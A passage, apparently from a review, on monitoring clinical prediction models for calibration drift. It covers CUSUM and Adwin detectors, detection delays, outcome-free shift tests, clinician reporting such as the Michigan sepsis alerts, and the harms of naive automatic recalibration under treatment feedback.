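Here p is the patient's predicted risk and R is the rise in the odds of death that the chart is designed to detect. With R = 1.5 and a predicted risk of 10%, a death adds 0.36 to the total and a survival subtracts 0.05. The death of a patient with a 50% risk adds only 0.18, because it is less surprising. The total can't go below zero, so a long run of good results can't mask a later rise. While the model's predictions are accurate, the total keeps falling back towards zero. If the odds of death have risen by half, it climbs until it crosses the limit.

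*Use of risk-adjusted CUSUM charts to monitor 30-day mortality in Danish hospitals* (Rasmussen, Ulrichsen and Nørgaard, 2018) describes such charts in routine use. The charts covered 441,352 admissions to 24 hospital units in 2015, and the expected risks came from a model fitted to the previous year's patients. The researchers designed the charts to detect a rise of R = 1.5 and set the limits by simulation so that each hospital would have one false alarm in 25 years. The charts raised eight alarms in 2015, compared with about one expected by chance alone. The estimated average time to detect the rise ranged from 40 to 92 days across the hospitals, with a median of 50.

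Those times assume that someone updates the chart as soon as each patient's 30-day outcome is known. In practice, the hospitals got their charts once a month, about three months late. One chart crossed its limit in late February, and the analysts examined the alarm in June. By then they could see that mortality had risen for only a few weeks before dropping below its 2014 level.

The alarm didn't identify a cause either. The analysts found excess deaths among patients with pneumonia, chronic lung disease and hip fractures, which Rasmussen and colleagues attributed to poor care. Other quality measures later supported this explanation for hip fractures and lung disease. But software maintaining the 2014 model could have treated the same alarm as calibration drift and raised every patient's predicted risk in June to match a rise in deaths that had already ended.

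A CUSUM of this type checks only for a shift in everyone's odds by the same factor. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, extend it to changes in the calibration slope, so it can also detect predictions that have become too extreme. Their chart needs only predictions and outcomes, so a hospital could run it on a vendor's model without access to the model's internal workings. They tested it on simulated data and on a neural network that distinguishes vehicles from animals, not on patients.

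### The Vanderbilt detection system

Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Calibration Drift in Clinical Prediction Models to Inform Model Updating*, built a detector that follows calibration across the whole range of risk and also picks out data for the update. The VA surgery study used this detector. It works in four steps:

1. Software maintains a calibration curve, which converts a predicted risk into the risk that recent outcomes suggest. Each new outcome moves the curve slightly in whichever direction would have fitted that outcome better, a technique called online stochastic gradient descent.
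2. For each patient, the software records the gap between the model's prediction and the curve. If the model predicts 10% and the curve gives 7%, the error is three percentage points.
3. An algorithm called Adwin (adaptive windowing) searches the series of errors for a change. As *One or two things we know about concept drift* (2024) explains, it considers each point at which it could cut the series in two and looks for the largest difference between the average before and the average after. The Vanderbilt version raises an alarm only if the errors have grown, so an improvement won't set it off.
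4. Along with the alarm, Adwin returns a window of recent patients who reflect the model's current performance. The update learns from them.

The fourth step addresses a problem with fixed windows. Suppose a new treatment arrives on 1 June and the hospital updates its model on 1 August using the latest twelve months of patients. Ten of those months come from before the treatment, so the update will correct only a small part of the error. In simulations, the windows that Adwin returned contained mostly patients from after the drift began. But an early alarm leaves few patients in the window, so it will often justify only a small correction. The lung transplant comparison showed the risk of letting software refit a model on too few deaths.

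The Vanderbilt method's calibration curve is a logistic regression, but the model it monitors doesn't have to be. Davis and colleagues applied the method to random forests in the VA surgery study, so Franck and colleagues seem to have misread it when they write that it works only for logistic regression. The VA study can't show how late the alarms were, because real records don't mark the date when drift began.

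### The delay in numbers

A simple calculation gives a sense of the delay. Suppose the model predicts a mortality of p₀, the true rate has changed to p₁, and the hospital runs a single test on patients admitted after the change. A two-sided 5% test wrongly flags a correct model 5% of the time. To have an 80% chance of catching the change, the test needs this many patients:

n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

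Detecting a rise from 10% to 13% requires (0.588 + 0.283)² / 0.03², or about 840 patients. At 400 admissions a month, it takes about two months to admit them and another 30 days to learn whether the last of them survived. The table gives the same calculation for other changes.

| Change in 30-day mortality | Patients needed | Months to admit them | Months until outcomes are known |
|---|---|---|---|
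| 10% to 13% | 840 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| 10% to 15% | 320 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 10% to 20% | 90 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 1% to 1.3% | 9,400 | 23 | 24 |
| 1% to 1.5% | 3,500 | 8.8 | 9.8 |
| 1% to 2% | 980 | 2.4 | 3.4 |

Detecting drift depends far more on the number of deaths than on the number of patients. The model would have predicted about 84 deaths among the 840 patients and about 94 among the 9,400. A hospital therefore needs nearly two years to gather about the same amount of evidence for an outcome that affects 1% of patients as it would gather in two months for one that affects 10%. Even then, it has a one-in-five chance of missing the change.

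A week's admissions are enough to detect a large change, such as mortality doubling from 10%. Nearly all the delay then comes from waiting for the outcomes, and having more patients doesn't shorten that wait.

Pooling data from several hospitals shortens the time needed to collect enough patients. The VA data contain about 13,000 operations a month, so they would supply 9,400 patients in about three weeks. But a pooled monitor averages over its hospitals, so it can miss a change at one of them.

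### What repeated testing adds

The calculation assumes a single test, but a monitor tests repeatedly. If a hospital runs a new test with a 5% false-alarm rate on each month's 400 patients, it has about an even chance each month of catching the rise from 10% to 13%. If nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. A hospital with 20 models would get about one false alarm a month, and someone would have to deal with each.

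To keep the risk of a false alarm near 5% for the whole year, each of the twelve tests has to use a stricter threshold of about 0.4%. Detecting the rise from 10% to 13% then takes about 1,450 patients instead of 840, or 3.6 months of admissions, not counting the 30-day wait. A CUSUM needs somewhat fewer patients because it accumulates evidence. By a standard approximation, one tuned to this rise and limited to one false alarm in 25 years would need about 1,100 on average.

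Quality-control statisticians describe this trade-off with the average run length, the average number of observations before a chart raises a false alarm. If the limit is fixed, the risk of a false alarm varies as the mix of patients changes. Franck and colleagues recommend recalculating the limit by simulation so that the chance of a false alarm stays the same at every step.

Every threshold trades slower detection against more false alarms. *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (2025) describes the usual view that slow detectors leave outdated models in place, while oversensitive ones cause needless updates that can make the model less accurate. The right balance depends on what an alarm triggers, since a false alarm that leads to a phone call does much less harm than one that replaces the model.

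### Detectors that do not need outcomes

Some monitors do not use outcomes, because outcomes arrive late. The fullest clinical test of such monitors is in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* (2025), in which Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues used records from 2010 to 2020 of 143,049 patients on the general medical wards of seven Toronto hospitals. Their neural network used 91 variables, such as laboratory results, to estimate each day a patient's risk of dying in hospital within two weeks.

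Comparing 91 variables directly between two groups of patients is difficult, so the researchers compared the model's predictions instead. They took this idea from the black-box shift estimator in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018). The original method estimates how common an outcome has become without observing it. Suppose a model flags 80% of patients who will die and 10% of those who will survive. When mortality is 10%, it flags 17% of all patients. If it starts to flag 24%, mortality must have risen to 20%, since 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.24.

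The model doesn't have to be accurate or well calibrated for this to work. But Lipton and colleagues assume that both the patients who die and the patients who survive look the same as they did before. A new treatment breaks this assumption. If it saves half of the patients who would have died, and they arrive looking just as ill, the model will still flag 17% and the estimate of mortality will stay at 10%.

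To decide whether the predictions had shifted, the Toronto researchers used a test called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It starts with a measure of similarity between two patients, which is 1 when their predictions are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The squared discrepancy is then:

MMD² = average similarity within the old group + average similarity within the new group − 2 × average similarity between the groups

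If the two groups have the same distribution of predictions, the discrepancy is about zero. The test also detects changes that leave the average the same, such as when every old patient had a predicted risk of 20% but half the new ones have 5% and half have 35%. A common way to judge significance is to shuffle the patients between the groups many times and count how often the shuffled discrepancy is as large as the real one.

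Subasri and colleagues chose this combination because it did best on artificial shifts, which they made by adding noise to the data or swapping variables. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) cites a less favourable result for MMD, from models that grade diabetic eye disease. In the imaging work, MMD compares image features rather than the model's predictions, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

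### What the Toronto monitor found

The monitor detected a shift between academic and community hospitals, and in patients from nursing homes or other acute hospitals. Patients under 65 differed from the rest, and the difference was larger at younger ages. There was no significant difference between men and women. The monitor found no shift when the researchers treated the pandemic as one long period, but a 14-day rolling window detected one in April 2020, during the first wave. The result therefore depended on the length of the window.

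Some of these shifts were harmful. When doctors at one hospital changed how often they ordered BNP and D-dimer tests, the AUC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. After the change in BNP testing, the AUC for patients with nervous system diseases fell by 0.26. An outcome-based monitor of the whole population could easily have missed losses confined to such groups.

The researchers then let the monitor trigger retraining, in a simulation that ran from March 2019 to August 2020. The best settings used 1,000 hospital stays for each test, a significance threshold of 0.01, and the previous 60 days of data for retraining. Updating after a detected shift worked better than updating at fixed intervals. Longer training made the model perform worse, because it overfitted the recent patients and lost what it had learned from earlier ones.

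It is unclear how much retraining helped. The paper reports that it raised the AUC by 0.44 over the unchanged model during the pandemic. If this is an ordinary difference, the unchanged model's AUC was at most 0.56, little better than chance, because the AUC can't exceed 1. Yet the same model had AUCs between 0.75 and 0.87 in the various diagnostic groups. An improvement is credible, but not one of this size, unless the figure is in some other unit. The researchers measured ranking and classification rather than calibration, so the study doesn't show whether the predicted risks became accurate.

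The simulation also shows that an alarm may come too early for retraining, which requires outcomes even if detection doesn't. The researchers chose 60 days of data partly to allow for the delay in recording outcomes. The monitor can raise an alarm within weeks of a sudden change, but the software then has almost no outcomes from which to learn the right correction. A person who gets the alarm can look for a cause while outcomes are being recorded.

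### What each kind of detector misses

A detector that doesn't use outcomes will raise alarms over harmless changes. If a hospital opens a ward for elderly patients, the average age and the average predicted risk both rise. The model already takes age into account, so its predictions may all still be correct, but the detector will report a shift anyway. Daily checks also produce alarms by chance. With a threshold of 0.01, 550 days of checks would produce five or six, and these would tend to come in runs because each 14-day window shares 13 days with the next.

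A more serious weakness is that such a detector can't detect a change in the relation between predictors and outcome. In the British heart surgery registry, it could have detected that patients were getting older but not that surgery was getting safer. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (2017), a Vanderbilt thesis, found that the calibration of different models of acute kidney injury diverged at the same time as the associations between predictors and outcome changed.

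A monitor that tracks only the predictions also misses some changes in the inputs. The Toronto monitor did not flag the new troponin test, which was correct if the model's predictions were still accurate. But it would also have raised no alert if the spread of predictions had stayed the same while patients' actual risks had changed.

Outcome-based detectors can catch a changed relation, but only late. They also wrongly flag treatment feedback as drift and can miss drift in small groups. In the VA study, the pneumonia model's calibration worsened in men but stayed stable in women, who had only 9% of the operations. Davis and colleagues monitored everyone together, so the alarms and updates mostly reflected the men. A separate monitor for women would avoid this, but it would take about ten times as long as a monitor for men to detect a change of the same size.

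## Changes that clinicians can notice before the data show them

A drift detector needs data from new patients, and usually their outcomes, before it can raise an alarm. Hospital staff sometimes know about a change earlier. They may know the date of a planned change, such as a new laboratory test, understand how a change will affect one of the model's predictors, or notice that the predictions no longer fit the patients they are treating. People often have only one of these kinds of knowledge. For example, an IT manager may know the date of a software upgrade but not that a sepsis model depends on that software. A night nurse who sees that most alerts are wrong may not know the cause.

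In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 letter to the New England Journal of Medicine, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues drew up a checklist to help hospitals use all three.

### Advance notice of a planned change

Coding rules usually change on a date known in advance. When American hospitals moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases, the standard list of diagnosis codes, a model built on the old codes could become inaccurate overnight. The *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* cites an analysis of insurance claims from more than 18 million adults, in which one in six diagnostic categories rose or fell in frequency by more than 20% at the switch.

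New American payment codes for sepsis had a larger effect. Recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost at once, while recorded mortality among sepsis patients fell, which suggests that hospitals had begun to record milder cases. Software that recalibrated a model on those records would have treated a change in billing as a change in disease, an error that billing staff could have warned against.

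An urban hospital that buys rural primary care practices also knows well ahead of time that its patient population will change. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* recommends using this sort of knowledge to plan adjustments before a disruptive shift occurs. The hospital can check which models use the affected data and decide in advance not to let software update them on records that mix the old system with the new.

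But the date of a change is only a warning that something might go wrong. Only one in six diagnostic categories jumped by more than 20% when the codes changed, so a hospital that retrained its models at every announcement would often do so unnecessarily.

### Understanding what a change does to a predictor

Older troponin tests were positive almost exclusively after a heart attack, but high-sensitivity tests can be positive in a variety of conditions. A cardiologist who knows this can predict that a model that treats any detectable troponin as a warning sign will now overestimate the risk of a heart attack in many patients. Making this prediction requires knowing how the test has changed and how the model uses it, but doesn't require outcome data.

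Order sets, bundles of tests that a doctor can request with one click, are a less obvious example. The supplement cites a study in which, for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the time of the order mattered more to a predictive model than the result did. Doctors tend to order a test because they are worried, so the order carries information about the patient. Suppose a model adds 1 to a patient's log-odds of sepsis whenever someone orders a lactate test. If the hospital then puts lactate into the order set for every admission, a patient whose predicted risk would have been 5% gets about 12.5% instead, though nothing about the patient has changed. A doctor who helped design the order set could have foreseen this.

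Clinicians who reason this way can predict the direction of an error more easily than its size, and the error may turn out not to matter. The new troponin test, for example, caused no detectable shift at the two Toronto hospitals that adopted it.

### A mismatch at the bedside

Finlayson and colleagues also ask clinicians to watch for disagreement between a model's predictions and their own judgement, even when they can't explain it. The predictions might make less sense in an outpatient clinic than on the wards, or seem to overestimate illness in one season. Such disagreement can reveal a change that nobody planned or announced.

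A clinician's impression from one patient is weak evidence that a model is miscalibrated, because one outcome can't prove a probability wrong. If the predicted risk of death is 10%, most such patients will recover and about one in ten will die even when the prediction is correct. Clinicians can sensibly report a mismatch only when it is large or when they have seen it in many patients.

### How the checklist divides the work

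The checklist has 14 questions about changes in technology, in patients and settings, and in behaviour. For most of them it gives separate tasks to frontline clinicians and to a governance committee, which is a group with both clinical and technical members that oversees the hospital's models. These are some of the main ones:

| Change | Governance committee | Frontline clinicians |
|---|---|---|
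| New device or laboratory test | Find out in advance when devices change, and compare them with what the model expects | Flag changes in how staff collect data |
| New record software | Review how variables map to the model before the switch, then monitor its inputs and outputs | Flag mapping errors and models that behave differently after the update |
| New patient groups, for instance after a merger | Monitor the patient mix and look for groups with poorer accuracy | Report patients unlike those the service usually sees |
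| New treatment | Monitor accuracy and calibration | Flag models that begin to predict too much or too little risk |
| New payment incentive | Ask clinical and administrative groups about coming changes in coding | Flag models that depend on diagnosis codes |
| New disease or other unexpected event | Monitor performance and keep channels open for reports | Flag models that the event may affect |

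The committee is also responsible for making reports easy to submit. It should tell whoever made a report that it has noted the concern and, where appropriate, what it has done in response.

Most of this division makes sense. It takes a committee to compare thousands of predictions with outcomes, but the committee may never hear about a new template that nurses see their colleagues starting to use. Some of the frontline tasks look unrealistic, though. Clinicians can't flag a model for depending on diagnosis codes unless they know its inputs, which vendors often don't disclose. Noticing that a model has begun to slightly overestimate risk requires counting outcomes across many patients, which is the committee's job.

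The checklist is also advice that has not been tested as a method. In most of its examples, researchers found the problem by analysing data. In one, an intensive care mortality model suddenly performed worse when a hospital replaced its record software, and the researchers traced the drop to the new software recording the same measurements differently. Bedside staff raised the alarm only in the Michigan example.

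### The sepsis alerts at the University of Michigan

The Epic Sepsis Model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and Michigan's wards received an alert when the score reached 6. The hospital's clinical AI committee turned off the alerts in April 2020. According to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, nurses had reported that the number of alerts felt untenable.

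Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired that committee, attribute the model's spurious alerts to dataset shift: the pandemic had changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. Suppose, for example, that 30 of 100 feverish patients have bacterial sepsis. The hospital then admits 200 more with fever from COVID-19, of whom 10 also have bacterial sepsis. The share of feverish patients with bacterial sepsis falls from 30% to 13%, but a model with a fixed weight for fever does not adjust to the change.

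The committee's chair, Karandeep Singh, later worked with a different group of researchers to count the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* lines the hospitals up by the date of their first COVID-19 case and gives daily averages for each week:

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
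|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 4 weeks after | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the third week before the first case and the third week after it, alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, so the nurses were right about the volume. Cancelled operations removed healthier patients, which explains part of the rise in the share of patients with an alert. But even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the share only from 9% to 14%. The rest of the rise must have come from patients who were sicker than before or had a different illness.

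The study did not measure accuracy, so it can't show that the extra alerts were false alarms. More than a quarter of patients in hospital during the first wave died or needed a transfer to intensive care, and some alerts may have correctly identified people who were deteriorating. Even correct alerts could have been unhelpful, because many hospitals respond to a sepsis alert on the assumption that the infection is bacterial.

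The case is weaker evidence that clinicians can notice a change before the data show it. The nurses were certainly faster than any monitor of calibration could have been, but the software was already counting its own alerts, and a very simple monitor of those counts might have matched the nurses. At a hospital of the study's average size, with about 290 patients, a daily chart of the share of patients with an alert would have an upper control limit of about 14%, three standard deviations above the usual 9%. The average share passed that level two weeks after the first case, while Michigan's pause came between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission. However, a real chart would need somewhat wider limits because the same patients can trigger alerts day after day, and the nurses may have complained well before the committee acted.

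### The same model before the pandemic

Drift can't be the whole explanation, because the model had performed badly at Michigan before COVID-19. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. Its AUC was 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations, and the model missed 1,709 of those (67%). It raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%), and only about one in eight of these involved sepsis.

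The developer, Epic, objected that the Michigan team had set the alert threshold too low, according to Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*. A higher threshold would have produced fewer alerts but missed more than 67% of the sepsis cases. It would not have changed the AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

Singh, the head of the Michigan committee, blamed the way Epic had built the model. He explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the developers identified sepsis from billing codes and timed its onset by the clinician's response, such as an order for antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised.

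Even in a normal year, seven out of eight alerted hospitalisations were false alarms by this measure. The pandemic added many more alerts to a model that had never worked well, and the nurses found the number of alerts untenable. Recalibrating the model on patients from April 2020 would not have made its ranking of patients useful.

Michigan must also have turned the alerts back on at some point. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that all four health systems they studied, including Michigan, used the original version for live alerts until they installed the new one. Their Michigan data on the new version begin in November 2024. The new version ranked patients better at every site, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations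 were still using the original.

### Reports and overrides compared with detectors

No published study seems to have compared clinicians' reports or overrides with a statistical detector on the same drifting prediction model, measuring both speed and false alarms. The closest evidence comes from rule-based alerts, which appear when a patient meets fixed conditions, such as taking a certain drug without a recent blood test, and involve no predicted risk.

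In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Two produced too many alerts, and users reported both almost immediately. After a software upgrade, for example, the system recommended mammograms and Pap smears for a healthy two-month-old boy.

The other two failures stopped alerts from appearing and lasted for years. A reminder to test the thyroid function of patients on the heart drug amiodarone began to fail in November 2009, when someone changed the drug's internal code. One of the researchers discovered this by chance in February 2013, while demonstrating the system. A reminder to screen two-year-olds for lead failed for 850 days, during which the system should have shown it about 177,000 times. The researchers found that failure by plotting how often each of 201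 alerts appeared.

People evidently notice unwanted alerts much more easily than missing ones, and the same should be true of alerts from prediction models. A nurse sees every false alarm from a sepsis model, but when the model underestimates a patient's risk, there is no alert to complain about. A retrospective study identified the 1,709 hospitalisations with missed sepsis at Michigan.

Simple counting can find some of the failures that people miss. *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records* summarises a comparison in which each of six statistical methods found the known malfunctions in four alert systems. Someone had already discovered these malfunctions, so the comparison doesn't show whether software would have found them sooner than users did.

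Software that monitors how often alerts fire can't detect an alert that has been wrong since it was installed, because its rate never changes. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Cranky comments*, looked for such failures in the comments that clinicians type when they override an alert. At Partners HealthCare, the Boston hospital group that includes Brigham and Women's, 120 rules had received at least ten comments. After checking a sample against patients' records, the researchers judged 62 of the rules broken and another 13 in need of improvement. One rule warned of low potassium whenever the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" instead of a number. Fixing that rule cut its alerts from 977 to 474 a week.

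The remaining 45 rules, more than a third of those with comments, worked as intended. Ranking the rules by comment frequency did not help to separate faulty rules from working ones, with an AUC of 0.487, slightly worse than chance. Ranking them by the share of comments with irritated words or punctuation gave 0.723, and 16 of the top 20 rules had a real fault. A text classifier did only a little better, at 0.738. Before the study, nobody who could act on the comments received them, and a student had noticed their tone by accident. The organisation now emails them every day to the team that maintains the rules.

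These results may not carry over to prediction models. A doctor can prove the alert wrong by checking one chart and finding that the patient already takes a beta blocker, but a single chart can rarely prove a predicted risk of 12% wrong. Comments about a prediction model would probably be more useful for exposing faulty inputs than for measuring calibration.

Override rates without comments are even harder to interpret. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it 59.6% of the time, but their most common reason was that they planned to repeat the measurement. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* notes that override rates for one alert depended on the number of patients and how ill they were. A detector that monitored overrides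 could therefore falsely signal drift during a busy week.

Clinicians may also override an alert without giving a useful reason. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study from two Saudi hospitals, found that clinicians selected no reason for 37.7% of overrides. They typed a comment for fewer than 0.5%, and 68% of those comments were meaningless, such as a single letter repeated.

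One way round this is to have clinicians review randomly chosen cases instead of waiting for complaints. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes this for AI systems that grade the output of other AI systems, such as programs that write clinical notes. Clinicians would audit a random sample, and a CUSUM chart would track how often they disagreed with the AI's grades. If the chart crossed its limit, people would review the whole system, including whether the patients had changed. The proposal is untested, but it would show how many cases clinicians had checked and found nothing wrong with, which voluntary reports do not.

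### Why staff miss or misread a change

Staff often don't report the problems they see. *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use* surveyed Swiss physicians, who had formally reported about 70% of incidents involving the reliability of electronic records but only 29.7% of those involving usability. Some said that nobody responded when they reported a problem. A poorly calibrated model probably resembles a usability problem more than a crash, since it continues to run. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* gives a hypothetical example in which doctors ignore an unhelpful AI product and never tell the manufacturer.

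The people who maintain these systems often rely on clinicians to report errors. In Australian interviews for *Strategies used to detect and mitigate system-related errors over time*, informatics staff said that errors were hard to detect without clinicians' help. A lack of complaints is therefore poor evidence that a model is working.

Slow changes are difficult to see at the bedside. A doctor who looks after 30 patients a month will see about three deaths if mortality is 10% and about four if it is 13%. Chance alone moves the monthly number up or down by one or two. The supplement to the checklist describes a cardiovascular model that became miscalibrated as more patients took cholesterol-lowering statins. The change built up over years, and finding it took an analysis of the model's predictions.

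Published cases may also make clinicians look better at noticing changes than they are. People write up complaints that led to a discovery but not those that led nowhere, so we cannot calculate how often complaints are right. Accounts written afterwards tend to make the cause look clearer than it was. The Michigan nurses reported too many alerts, and the explanation about fever appears in the committee's later account. By November 2021, the study of 24 hospitals, which shares an author with that account, described dataset shift only as a possible cause.

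A memorable case can lose its details as people repeat it. Digital Health Insights presents the poor results from 2018 and 2019 as if the pandemic had caused them. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* uses the sepsis alerts as an example of drift and adds that they probably disrupted care, although the 24-hospital study did not measure whether they did. A committee that remembers the story this way may suspect drift when a model has been inaccurate from the start. It may also prepare for another pandemic and overlook a new billing code. These risks are plausible, but nobody seems to have studied how memorable cases affect hospitals' decisions about drifting models.

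Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output against one's own evidence, weakens bedside judgement, and a clinician who has adopted the model's prediction has no disagreement to report. The evidence comes mostly from mammography. Early studies suggested that software for marking suspicious areas helped radiologists, but the supplement cites later analyses in which they performed worse when using it. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which incorrect AI suggestions swayed radiologists at every level of experience, especially the inexperienced. Reading an image differs from judging a risk of sepsis, so the size of the effect may differ.

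The bias can also affect the recorded outcomes. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had taken a culture and given antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to do both. A false alarm could then enter the data as a correct prediction. They found no change in the rate of sepsis after the hospitals switched to the new model, which makes a large effect less likely, but the hospitals had already been using the old model's alerts.

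## How automatic recalibration can do harm

Recalibration software treats every gap between predicted and observed events as an error in the model. Sometimes the gap exists because doctors treated the patients the model flagged, and the software then changes predictions that were right. In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) call this practice naive updating and trace its problems to mistaking the effect of treatment for drift.

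### A worked case of treatment feedback

Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 40% risk of a serious complication without treatment, and the model correctly predicts 40%. Doctors treat anyone with a predicted risk of 30% or more, and treatment halves the risk.

1. The model predicts 400 events. Every patient is above the threshold, so doctors treat all 1,000, and 200 have the event.
2. The O:E is 0.5. The software lowers the log-odds by 0.98, which turns a prediction of 40% into 20%.
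3. Another 1,000 patients arrive, just as ill as the first. Their predicted risk is 20%, so doctors treat none of them, and 400 have the event.
4. The O:E is now 2. The software raises the prediction back to 40%, and the cycle starts again.

If the hospital had left the model alone, 200 patients in every 1,000 would have had the event. With the updates, an average of 300 in every 1,000 have it.

These patients' risk is 40% without treatment and 20% with it. A doctor deciding whether to treat them needs the 40% figure, but the outcomes alone don't show which of the two risks the software has measured.

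The cycle depends on doctors treating most of the patients. If they treat only 40%, perhaps because many doctors ignore the model, the observed rate is 32%. The software lowers the prediction to 32%, which understates the risk without treatment but is still above the threshold, so nobody loses treatment.

Feedback can also make predictions worse for untreated patients. If the data also include another 1,000 patients with a true and predicted risk of 10%, the model predicts 500 events in total, and 300 occur. An intercept update that matches the predicted total to the observed total lowers the predicted risk to about 25% in the high-risk group and about 5% in the low-risk group, half the latter's true risk. Software that also estimates a slope would get 20% and 10%, with a slope of 0.45. In a routine report, that slope would look like ordinary overly extreme predictions.

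Liley and colleagues studied what happens when treatment increases smoothly with predicted risk, without a sharp threshold. Each new prediction is then a function of the previous one:

new prediction = h(old prediction)

A higher prediction leads to more treatment and therefore fewer events, so h slopes downwards. Liley and colleagues prove that h maps exactly one prediction to itself. If h has a slope of −1 or steeper at that point, the predictions swing between two values, as in the worked case. The predictions settle if doctors respond gently enough to them.

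Even if the predictions settle, the result isn't necessarily good for patients. Suppose doctors treat a share of patients equal to the predicted risk, such as 40% of patients when the prediction is 40%. The rule is then h(p) = 0.4 × (1 − p/2), and successive predictions are 40%, 32%, 33.6% and eventually 33.3%. The model is then perfectly calibrated, because its prediction includes the effect of the treatment it prompts. But 333 patients in every 1,000 have the event, compared with 320 when doctors used the original prediction. A good O:E after an update therefore doesn't prove that the update helped.

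Naive updating is safe when nobody acts on the predictions. Liley and colleagues give the example of surgeons who use EuroSCORE II only to tell patients their risk.

### What the simulations found

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, measured how much treatment feedback can distort a model's apparent performance. They used a published model based on hospital records without changing it. When the model flagged a patient who had received no intervention, they added an intervention to the record with a chosen probability. If that patient had suffered the adverse outcome, they then erased the outcome with another chosen probability, to represent successful treatment.

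As both probabilities approached 1, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.24. An AUC this far below 0.5 makes the model appear to rank patients backwards. The flagged patients no longer had events, so almost all the remaining events were in patients whom the model had scored as lower risk. A hospital that relied on this figure might abandon a model that was helping to prevent nearly every event it could predict.

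In simulations of repeated retraining, the distorted outcomes also feed into the next model. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, used 130,000 intensive care admissions from Boston and New York. In the main experiment, they divided the Boston records into ten periods and trained a mortality model on the first. In the next period, they relabelled as survivals some of the deaths that the model had correctly predicted, then retrained and recalibrated the model on the altered records. They repeated this process in later periods. They set the alert threshold so that the model would catch 90% of deaths.

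Even when clinicians prevented only 5% of the correctly predicted deaths, the AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74 after one retraining. Specificity, the share of survivors whom the model correctly leaves unflagged, fell from 0.44 to 0.27. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk, as in the worked case. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), which summarises the published version of the study, reports that specificity fell by 9% to 39% after one retraining. The Boston drop is at the top of that range.

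The loss is surprisingly large for so few prevented deaths, and some of it may have another cause. The simulation also changed 1% of correctly predicted survivors to deaths, to represent neglect of patients the model had labelled low-risk. Such deaths are hard to predict, so a model that must still catch 90% of all deaths has to flag many more survivors to find them. The headline figures therefore probably combine the effects of successful treatment and assumed neglect.

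Using one model can also distort the data used to train another. Vaid and colleagues simulated a New York hospital group that used a model of acute kidney injury before developing a new mortality model. Of 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 followed a kidney injury. In the simulation, clinicians prevented half of the correctly predicted injuries, which removed 185 of those deaths from the data. The new mortality model's specificity was 0.54, compared with 0.63 on unaltered data, and this time the model overestimated risk. Staff who maintain a mortality model would therefore need to know about the kidney model.

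Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, had already warned that clinicians who act on an imperfect model change how often the outcome occurs in future data. It is less clear how often this matters in practice, because Ansari and Vaid's figures come from simulations in which the researchers chose how often treatment worked. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, observe that few such models have improved patients' outcomes, and a model that doesn't change outcomes produces no feedback. Automatic updating is therefore most concerning for the models that improve outcomes most. One model that has improved them, outside intensive care, is TREWS, a sepsis warning system that reduced hospital deaths and organ failure according to research cited by Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022)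 in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*.

### Predictions that confirm themselves

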